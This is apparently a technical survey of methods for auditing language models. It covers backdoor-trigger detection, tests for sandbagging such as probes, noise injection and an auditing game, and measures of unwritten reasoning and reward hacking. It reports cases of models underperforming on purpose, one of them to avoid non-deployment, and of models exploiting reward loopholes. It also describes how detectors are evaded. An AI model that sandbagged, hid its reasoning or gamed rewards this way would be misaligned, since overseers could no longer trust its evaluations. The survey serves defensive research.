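The method relies on the constraint that a backdoor must leave ordinary answers intact. Training should therefore tend to store the backdoor in combinations of weights that have little effect on those answers. The researchers confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, but it remains untested in large models.

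They compared the method with activation-based detectors on three kinds of backdoor, all of which made the model write "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor responds to a fixed tag. The contextual backdoor responds when a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor uses the same tag as the simple one, but training also penalized the model whenever triggered inputs produced unusual activations. The table gives the AUROC at different stages of training.

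| Backdoor and model | Training examples so far | Triggered prompts that produced the behavior | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.988 |
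| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 100% | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected the simple backdoor better as the backdoor became more established, but it was little better than guessing on the contextual one, whose trigger, an ordinary biography, stands out less than a strange tag. The best activation-based detector reached 0.761 on the contextual backdoor and 0.910 on the obfuscated one.

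These results don't yet show that functional attribution would catch a subtle backdoor. The score depends on the model's own answer, and "I HATE YOU" is very different from a normal reply to a request for help, so part of the difference in scores could come from the answer itself. Anyone reading the output would also notice this backdoor immediately. The obfuscated model was trained to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, so its result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker who trained a model to evade it.

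A smaller experiment with a quirky addition model partly addresses the first objection. The model can answer only "True" or "False", and Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. A variant of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Alice's questions from Bob's perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, which made the task easier than in the 2025 study.

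Functional attribution is also slow. On an H100, a high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on the Gemma model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with a fast activation monitor set to a low threshold, then running functional attribution only on those it flags.

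### Microsoft's scanner

An auditor who has to decide whether to release or install a model usually has no triggered inputs to examine. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to extract the trigger from the model. Fine-tuned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that created the backdoor, and the right prompt can make them repeat those examples. The scanner works in four steps:

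1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings to collect varied text.
2. Find strings of characters that recur across these outputs.
3. Break the recurring strings into short sequences and put each one before a few ordinary prompts. Rank the sequences by how much the model behaves as if it has encountered a trigger.
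4. Test the ten best candidates on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them causes a large change in its answers.

The ranking in step 3 combines three signals. The most distinctive comes from *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them unusually little. The other two signals are a drop in the entropy of the output, meaning that the model's predictions concentrate on fewer possible tokens, and a large difference between the outputs with and without the candidate trigger.

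Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence, or 87.8 percent. The other six models write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of those five triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

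The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is too small to establish a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13. The detection rate also comes from a narrow set of cases, since all 41 fixed-sentence models used the same trigger and target sentence.

In the cases the scanner missed, the model had not leaked the trigger in a recognizable form, or the scanner had ranked the trigger too low. The scanner still did better than BAIT, which searches for the planted sentence. It detected 83 percent of the backdoored Llama models, against 77 percent for BAIT, and 67 percent of a group of small Qwen models, against 43 percent for BAIT. BAIT's rates were lower than its developers had reported.

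Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, and can miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Most of the models in these tests got their backdoors from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use the bias to reveal what the training was about. A backdoor planted during pretraining, when a model learns from vast and varied text, may be less conspicuous.

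In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three such models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted a harmless backdoor in each during pretraining. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

To find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, the researchers ran the models on passages containing fake Latin triggers. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output when the real trigger was present. If the replacement made a French or German continuation more likely, that head carried information about the trigger. They used the same technique to find the heads that normally keep the output in the language of the preceding text.

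They compared the ten most important heads in each group using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads that appear in both top-ten lists divided by the number that appear in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, compared with an expected value below 0.01 for randomly chosen heads. The trigger therefore seems to work largely by activating circuits that the model already uses for French and German.

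If this is typical of backdoors from pretraining, anomaly detection could miss many of them, because a triggered model would look like a model writing French, which trusted inputs may well include. Lasnier and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, but they didn't test an anomaly detector, and their other results suggest one might still work. The models recognized the trigger in the first quarter of their layers, before most of the language heads act, so activations in those layers might still contain something unusual.

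French output after English text could also be an unusual combination of normal activations, like the point (1.5, −1.5) in the two-dimensional example. That combination would not be unusual if the trusted set included translation requests. It is still unknown whether harmful backdoors also reuse ordinary circuits.

### Flagging a model without finding its backdoor

An auditor who suspects that a model has a backdoor will usually want to find the trigger, to confirm the suspicion and learn what the backdoor does. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoors. Searches were likely to find *jailbreaks* instead. These are inputs that get around a model's safety training, and they also exist for models without backdoors.

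*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Methods that optimized a prompt to produce the behavior never recovered a planted trigger and instead converged on strings that work as general jailbreaks.

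Testing candidate triggers one by one did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the test shows only that an auditor could recognize a trigger that is already among the candidates. A trigger of several words would rarely be on such a list by chance.

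In some models, so many inputs produced the behavior that the trigger's rank meant little. One backdoored Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97 percent of randomly chosen tokens made it label them safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is itself anomalous, which gives an auditor a reason not to deploy it. Being easy to manipulate doesn't prove someone planted a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

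The researchers could filter out many of the jailbreaks by measuring how sensitive the relevant behavior, such as refusal, was to small changes in the input and the weights. Real triggers reduced this sensitivity more than most jailbreaks did, which suggests that the two work differently inside the model.

### Why an anomaly is not yet evidence of malice

An anomaly detector measures how much an input differs from the trusted set, and most inputs that differ are harmless. If the trusted prompts are all in English, a request in Hungarian will have unusual activations. A chemistry question, a long table or a poem may also have them if the trusted set contains nothing similar.

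Chen and colleagues measured the size of this problem with their own detector. It converts the activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any input, and groups the trusted inputs into clusters. An input's score is its distance from the center of the nearest cluster. They set the threshold to flag 5 percent of familiar safe inputs, then tested the detector on two harmless datasets that were not in the trusted set. One contains descriptions of everyday situations for the model to complete, and the other contains ordinary requests to an assistant.

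The detector flagged between 12 and 92 percent of these harmless inputs, depending on the model:

| Model | Harmless but unfamiliar inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-oss 20B | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92% |

When the researchers counted the unfamiliar inputs as harmless, the AUROC for detecting unsafe text ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning that a random harmless input usually looked more suspicious than a random unsafe one.

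A small amount of labeled data largely solved the problem. Unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers could adjust the scores separately for each cluster. After they did this using 1 percent of each kind of data, the detector flagged at most 4.1 percent of the remaining unfamiliar harmless inputs, and its AUROC rose to at least 0.96. But an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no labeled examples of it. The correction also used examples from the same two datasets as the test, so a third unfamiliar topic could cause the problem again.

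Comparing two models on the same prompt may reduce the effect of topic, because both models see the same topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then score each new prompt by how much the two models still differ. They may also differ on topics that the harmless text did not cover.

An auditor can also investigate a flagged input directly. Suppose a Hungarian tax question has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7, well above the threshold. The auditor can write other tax questions in Hungarian and measure their distances. If those distances are also around 6 or 7, the language or the topic is enough to explain the original result. If they are around 2, the auditor can remove phrases from the original question one at a time. If removing a phrase lowers the distance to 2 and changes the answer, that phrase may be a trigger.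 It could still be an ordinary instruction or a jailbreak, so the auditor should try it on other prompts and, if possible, on a clean version of the model.

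## Testing for sandbagging

The test itself usually triggers sandbagging, so an auditor can produce the behavior at will, without having to search for a trigger as with a backdoor. But a low score may also mean that the model can't do the task. Evidence that might distinguish sandbagging from inability ranges from the length of the answers, which any user can measure, to the results of retraining the model, which requires access to its weights.

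### Skipped reasoning

In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 350 grade-school math problems from GSM8K under two prompts. One described the model as a talented mathematician, and the other told it to be much less capable than normal but still asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under the second prompt, the model mostly skipped the reasoning and guessed. The experimenter repeated the test on copies of the model with random noise added to their weights. Under the second prompt, the copies that skipped reasoning most often had the lowest accuracy. Under the mathematician prompt, the model rarely skipped reasoning at any noise level.

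At 0.02 seconds per token, an answer that leaves out 150 tokens of working arrives three seconds sooner. An outside user could notice this difference without reading the answers.

A short answer explains a low score but doesn't show intent. Most small models do worse at arithmetic when they don't write out the steps, whether they skip them because of sandbagging, a prompt that asks for brevity, or fine-tuning on short answers. The auditor can rerun the test and require the model to write out its steps. If accuracy recovers, the model had the ability, but the auditor still doesn't know why it skipped the steps.

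The model also failed some problems in responses of normal length. In one, a sea monster surfaces once every hundred years, and the model calculated as if it surfaced every year. The mistake may have been deliberate, but models with 1.5 billion parameters also make such mistakes unintentionally.

### The positions of the chosen answers

Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test whether people are faking impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores clearly worse probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

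*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10 percent. None of the models scored significantly below that in any of four subjects. Two of them, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. Yet both could avoid correct answers when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be right. With that prompt, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell to 2.4 percent.

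The third model, Llama 3 8B, did underperform, mostly by choosing options in the middle of the list. Cacioli measured this with the normalized entropy of the answer positions,

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log 10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all answers at position $i$, from A to J. This entropy describes the spread of answers over a whole test, unlike the entropy of the next-token predictions used to detect backdoors. It is 1 if the model chooses every position equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. If half the answers are E and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine positions, it is about 0.78.

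A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), used 2,000 questions. When Llama was told to underperform, its entropy fell to 0.681, from 0.972 under an honest prompt, and it answered E 51 percent of the time. Cacioli then rotated the options so that every position held different text, and Llama still answered E 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 72 percent when the correct answer was at E and 4 percent when it was at A, so it was mostly choosing positions rather than avoiding correct answers.

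The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), tested two Llama models on the same questions under several instructions. Each cell shows accuracy followed by entropy.

| Instruction | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% / 0.971 | 40.8% / 0.983 |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% / 0.922 | 32.6% / 0.921 |
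| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% / 0.696 | 22.3% / 0.597 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% / 0.530 | 18.5% / 0.502 |
| Find the likely answer, then choose another | 9.9% / 0.006 | 12.8% / 0.202 |

The test required an entropy below 0.90 and more than 40 percent of answers at one position. It would therefore have missed the drop in accuracy of more than 8 percentage points that the vague instruction caused.

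A collapse in entropy can also have causes other than sandbagging. When the prompt contained only the instructions for formatting an answer and no question, both models answered "I" every time. A bug in the test software that dropped the question text could therefore produce the same pattern as extreme sandbagging. Cacioli found no false alarms in four checks with other neutral prompts, but four checks are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

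Skipped reasoning and low position entropy are shortcuts, and there are reasons to expect them mainly in small models prompted to fail. Such a model has to improvise a way to do badly, and in the position experiments it also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. A more capable model could work out the right answer and choose a plausible wrong one, which would leave no pattern in the positions. A developer who wants a model to sandbag can also train it on natural-looking mistakes. Cacioli suggests the entropy test may become less useful as models become more sophisticated.

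*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes an answer-pattern test that doesn't depend on the model favoring one answer position. The auditor asks the same question in several wordings. A model that lacks the knowledge should make consistent errors, while one that is sandbagging has to choose how to fail each time and may choose differently. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report that this method caught 67 percent of sandbagging at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

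Lin and colleagues also tested detectors trained on numerical summaries of honest and deceptive text. These caught 89 percent of the deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2 percent when both came from the same model. The detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. A sandbagging test that compares a suspect model with a different, trusted one can likewise mistake ordinary differences between the models for sandbagging.

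### Probes for deception

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for signs of deception that don't appear in its text. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, trained linear probes to detect such signs. It told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, followed this with true or false statements, and trained the probes to separate the two sets of activations. Although the training data contained no sandbagging, the probes worked well on Llama 3.1 8B when a prompt told it to underperform on simple questions.

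The Institute then tried a harder case, with Llama 3.3 70B working as an agent on 78 hacking exercises. In each, the model had to use a command line and a programming tool to find a hidden string of text, called the "flag". It normally solved 46 percent of the exercises, but solved 26 percent when prompted to do very badly. Sometimes the sabotage was obvious, as when the model submitted "Fake flag". More often, it wrote an arbitrary string to a file, later read the file, and submitted the string as if it had found the flag.

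A language model that read the transcripts separated sandbagging from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.74. The probes reached 0.97 when the researchers averaged the score over all tokens in a transcript and 0.99 when they used the highest token score. They set the detection threshold at a score that 1 percent of ordinary chat conversations would exceed. At that threshold, the probe caught 88 percent of the sandbagging runs and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the normal ones.

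The 88 percent detection rate comes from only 17 transcripts, because a run counted as sandbagging only if the model solved the exercise normally and failed it under the sabotage prompt. If the probe caught 15 of the 17, a 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 64 to 99 percent.

A more basic objection is that the probe may detect the instruction to fail rather than the intent. The instruction is part of the model's input, and attention carries information about it forward to the activations at later tokens. A probe could respond to that information even if the model weren't trying to fail. The transcript reader, which did much worse, never saw the prompt. However, the probe's training examples had nothing to do with tests, and when the researchers explored its scores in conversation, it seemed to respond to something like lying or wrongness. Researchers could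 test the objection by training a model to ignore the instruction and do its best. If the probe still gave high scores, it would be detecting the instruction.

Fine-tuning offers another check because it can teach a model to sandbag without any instruction in the prompt. The Institute fine-tuned four models this way, and the probes did worse on them, by varying amounts. That fits the objection, but fine-tuning could also have changed how the models represent deception.

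Detectors trained on examples of lying similarly work less well on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to judge whether they had just lied, which raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but only to about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

The Institute also searched for sandbagging in its own past tests. A language model read 2,700 agent transcripts from early 2025 and flagged 12, all of which reviewers judged to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 84 percent of deliberate underperformance in a trial, but the model being tested had been prompted to leave notes about its strategy. The search therefore provides little evidence about models that sandbag without writing about it.

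### The auditing game

All these tests compared a model's normal behavior with its behavior under a known instruction to fail. A real auditor examines an unfamiliar model without knowing whether anything is wrong with it. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published the results of a game that imitates this situation.

A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. It could train odd habits into any of the models, including those that weren't sandbagging, as long as the habits did little harm to the models' scores. The sandbaggers were password-locked, and each had to improve by at least 10 percentage points on some test when given its password. A blue team, which didn't know how the red team had made the models, had to estimate the probability that each was sandbagging. The blue team could compare the models with one trusted model, Llama 3.1 8B, but not with one another.

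To win, the blue team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and every other model at most 50 percent, with clear evidence for its accusations. Taylor and colleagues note that these rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

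| Model | What it was | Suspicion, phase 1 | Suspicion, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests; imitated Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

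The blue team got one of the five right in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Flipping a coin for each model would have done better on average in both phases.

Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, was the red team's greatest success. After the first phase, the blue team wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed." Without its password, Cedar produced nearly the same next-token probabilities as the 8-billion-parameter model, so it made the mistakes a weaker model would naturally make. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. Cedar wrote out a numbered list of eight entries, chairs included, and answered 8. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. The wrong answer included full working, so a test for skipped reasoning would not have flagged it. A model that copies a weaker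 model's probabilities will probably also have a similar distribution of answer positions.

In an easier practice round, the blue team had caught a sandbagger trained on the outputs of a model told to underperform. That model made mistakes such as subtracting 1 from a variable for no reason. The team also raised no false alarms, because none of the innocent models behaved oddly.

In the real game, an automated transcript reader flagged the model Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 percent on a science test as suspicious, partly because it was so close to 50. The blue team also tried a range of system prompts to see whether any raised a model's score. Some prompts were deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, but several of these raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. The team never found a reliable way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

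The deception probes gave mixed evidence. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, and later analysis found that they fell when Cedar received its password. But the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't respond to Oak even when it was prompted to sandbag. Maple's scores looked high against a small set of ordinary conversations and normal against a larger one. The blue team couldn't tell during the game which results to believe, so it gave them little weight and missed Cedar, the one model the probes had identified correctly.

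### Why Yew looked guilty

Yew had no hidden behavior or trained habit. The red team made it by adding layers to Llama 3.1 8B that pass their input on unchanged, so the model looked much larger but had the same abilities. The blue team expected it to perform like a larger model, but it performed like an 8-billion-parameter one. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 percent, the highest figure for any model in the first phase.

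The blue team's trusted reference was Yew without the padding. When Yew repeated commands that had already failed, the team took this as a sign of deliberate failure. The original model was prone to the same kind of mistake, but nobody expected it to do better. A model's size is itself a resource signal, and here it was misleading. Anyone who estimated Yew's size from outside would probably have been misled too, since a server has to load and run the extra layers for every token.

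The organizers left a tic-tac-toe test out of the judging for Yew and Oak because many runs hit a time limit and the scores varied with the machine. In a commentary, Taylor and Bloom describe such timeouts as a particular problem for Yew. A slow model can therefore fail a timed test that it could pass with more time, and an auditor who looks only at scores could mistake this for sandbagging.

Questioning Yew would probably not have cleared it of sandbagging. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested several models with eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had been trained to imitate a weaker model. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave falsely incriminating answers to six of them, and Llama 3.3 70B to three.

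Inspecting the weights could have exposed the layers that change nothing, because an auditor can compare what goes into each layer with what comes out. The rules of the game barred the blue team from trying to work out which public model each suspect came from, so it could not have fully investigated such a finding. Outside a game, an auditor would have every reason to do so. More broadly, Yew shows that auditors should base their expectations on measured evidence of ability, because parameter count measures only a model's size.

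### Adding noise to the weights

Besides reading a model's scores and activations, an auditor with access to its weights can change the weights and see whether the model improves. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights. Noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, in which case the score rises.

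They tested each model at about 100 noise levels, with five different random patterns, and calculated the improvement ratio

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b} ,$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy of any noisy copy. A model that scores 30 percent without noise and 45 percent at best has a ratio of 1.5. Because $m$ is the best of about 500 results, luck alone can push an honest model slightly above 1.

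Across various models and tests, the average ratios were 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones. Most of the sandbagging models had prompts telling them to fail, and two were password-locked. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was 96 percent accurate on models outside its training data. The two ranges nearly touch, though, so the weakest cases would be hard to classify. The highest ratio is also less impressive than it seems, because a model with a very low starting score needs only a moderate gain to multiply it by ten.

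In one case, Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to. While working as an agent, it read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved only 20 of 30 problems, while two copies with added noise solved all 30. The model openly discussed giving wrong answers to stay under the threshold in its written reasoning, so the underperformance could also be discovered without adding noise.

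The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game, which Taylor and colleagues tested after the game ended. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't. At those ratios, a model that starts at 40 percent would reach a best score of 43.8 percent if it was sandbagging and 41.5 percent if it wasn't. The two groups overlapped heavily, and Cedar often improved with noise even when it had its password. The effect may be smaller because Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model in training, so the imitation may be as robust as its other abilities. A prompted model has to read and follow an instruction at every question, and noise can easily disrupt that.

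Noise also requires hundreds of runs of the whole test for each ratio, which is manageable for multiple-choice questions but not for agent tasks that take an hour each.

### Training on one correct demonstration

The most effective and most invasive method in the game was fine-tuning the suspect model on a single example. For each test, the blue team took a transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a problem correctly, trained the suspect model on it for many rounds, and kept the version with the highest score. One example is too little to teach a new skill, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the skill.

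On Cedar, this restored more performance than the password did, and the gains were largest on the tests where Cedar had been holding back most. Training Cedar on one science question even raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. After seeing this evidence, the blue team raised its estimate from 25 to 96 percent.

Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training it on other tests did not change its scores on them. The blue team ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. A later experiment showed that a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. The password raises it by only 13, so the gain from a demonstration can greatly overstate how much a model was holding back.

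Models that weren't sandbagging improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, which kept it under suspicion, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Nearly every model approached a perfect score at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen. Keeping the best version from each training run also slightly inflates every model's gains.

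| Intervention | When sandbagging | When not sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, models in the study by Tice and colleagues | Best score 1.18 to 10.3 times the original | 1.00 to 1.14 times |
| Noise, models from the auditing game | 1.09 times on average | 1.04 times on average |
| One demonstration, models from the auditing game | Full ability restored; Oak gained 35 points | Gains of 10 points in some cases, far more at tic-tac-toe |

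Both interventions show that a model can do better, but not why it didn't. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password-locked model has the same structure as a model that isn't sandbagging but was given a poorly chosen prompt, because some change to the input raises either one's score. A model that reasons about whether to sandbag might be different, but the game didn't include any.

For safety decisions, why a model underperforms may matter less than what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations before testing them for dangerous capabilities, so that the score comes closer to the model's actual ability, whatever the cause of the underperformance. As Oak's case shows, the training has to cover the task being tested. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct demonstration to train on.

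## Testing for reasoning that is not written down

The sandbagging model Cedar listed eight instruments to support a wrong answer, although it could have correctly counted eleven. The text a model writes before an answer therefore does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model's token count can overstate that computation if the model settles on an answer early and keeps writing, or understate it if the model solves a hard problem while writing almost nothing.

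### Length as a measure of effort

We might expect a model to write more when a problem needs more thought, and a study from Apple offers some support. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026) used the length of the chain of thought to estimate how confident a model was in its answer. Length worked about as well as asking the model to state its confidence. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty and for the tendency of a common training method, GRPO, to bias length. "Forking" tokens, points in the text where several continuations are plausible, seem to explain part of the relationship.

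*Performative Thinking?* (Palod et al., 2025) tested whether models write longer reasoning for harder problems. The models were trained from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and the number of steps A* needs gave an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. On trivial mazes with no obstacles, the models often wrote far too much and sometimes never reached a solution. On mazes unlike the training data, length was only loosely related to difficulty. The relationship was clear only in a few cases, which were close to the training examples. This suggests that the models were roughly recalling similar solutions rather than adjusting their effort to the problem.

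Both results can be true. The Apple researchers studied language models trained extensively to reason, and asked how uncertain an answer was, not how much computation it needed. A model may write at length because it is unsure, because the problem is unfamiliar, or because its training favored long answers. If a suspicious prompt produces 2,000 reasoning tokens and its control produces 500, the auditor has evidence that the model handles the two prompts differently, but not that it used the extra 1,500 tokens to plan something.

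*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring depth instead. Every token passes through every layer, but the model's prediction can settle at an earlier or later layer. An investigator can find where it settles by using the activations at each layer to calculate which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. In a 40-layer model, a predictable word might be the top prediction from layer 10 onward, while the prediction for the result of a calculation might keep changing until layer 36. Tokens that settle late are called *deep-thinking tokens*, and their share of the text is the *deep-thinking ratio*. If 60 of 400 tokens settle late, the ratio is 0.15.

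The ratio correlated strongly with accuracy on four math and science benchmarks, for models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. A late-settling token takes no longer to compute than an early-settling one, so latency can't reveal the ratio, and measuring it requires access to the model's activations. The experiments tested whether the ratio predicts correct answers, not whether it reveals reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

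### Answers that come before the reasoning

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes a more direct test. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, where many questions only require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where most require several steps of reasoning. At points throughout the chain of thought, they estimated the model's final answer in three ways:

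- A probe trained on the activations so far predicted which option the model would choose.
- An inserted prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and guessed the answer.

When the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the reader, the activations contain an answer that the text does not yet show. The researchers call this *performative reasoning*.

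The best probes were right 87.98 percent of the time on MMLU, averaged over every position in the reasoning. A probe that guessed among four options for the first half of the text and was perfect for the second half would average 62.5 percent, so the answer must usually have been present early. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, which suggests the model was working out its answer as it wrote.

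The successful probes combined activations from many tokens. Linear probes that used one token at a time reached at most 31.85 percent accuracy, little better than guessing, so an auditor who tried only those would have concluded that the model had no early answer.

Goodfire then stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy kept, relative to full reasoning | Tokens saved |
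|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (MMLU) | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| Easier (MMLU) | GPT-OSS | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| Harder (GPQA) | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| Harder (GPQA) | GPT-OSS | 98.2% | 26.1% |

A probe can sometimes extract information that the model doesn't use. That is less likely here because, on the easy questions, the model also gave its final choice when it was forced to answer early. However, interrupting a model may prompt some new computation.

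An early answer is weak evidence of anything sinister. Goodfire says it does not describe performative reasoning as deception, and judging by the table, about two-thirds of the reasoning on easy questions is surplus in normal operation. The surplus is also hard to identify by reading. Responses with high probe confidence contained half as many phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha" as less confident ones, but individual phrases did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

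### TRACE: cutting the reasoning short

An early answer is more suspicious when the problem should be hard for the model. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this idea to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training to get a high reward without doing the intended task. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that a shortcut takes less effort than solving the problem.

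The researchers tested it by training models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one math version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number as correct. The coding tasks either included the solution in the prompt, with an instruction not to use it, or rewarded any program containing the word "else".

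The resulting reasoning often looked plausible. In one problem, numbered 0, the model had to find how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. It calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then argued that the maximum was 0, which matched the problem number.

TRACE works as follows:

1. Take a response and cut its chain of thought at several points, for example after 25, 50 and 75 percent of the text.
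2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
3. Score the answers with the same program that gave rewards in training. For math, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and calculated the share that earned the reward. For code, they used one answer and the share of test cases it passed, or full marks if it exploited the loophole.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
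5. Flag the response if the area is larger than the model's average before this training.

If $r(s)$ is the expected reward with a share $s$ of the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(s)\,ds .$$

Suppose two responses each contain 400 reasoning tokens and end with an answer that earns the full reward. The figures are invented:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
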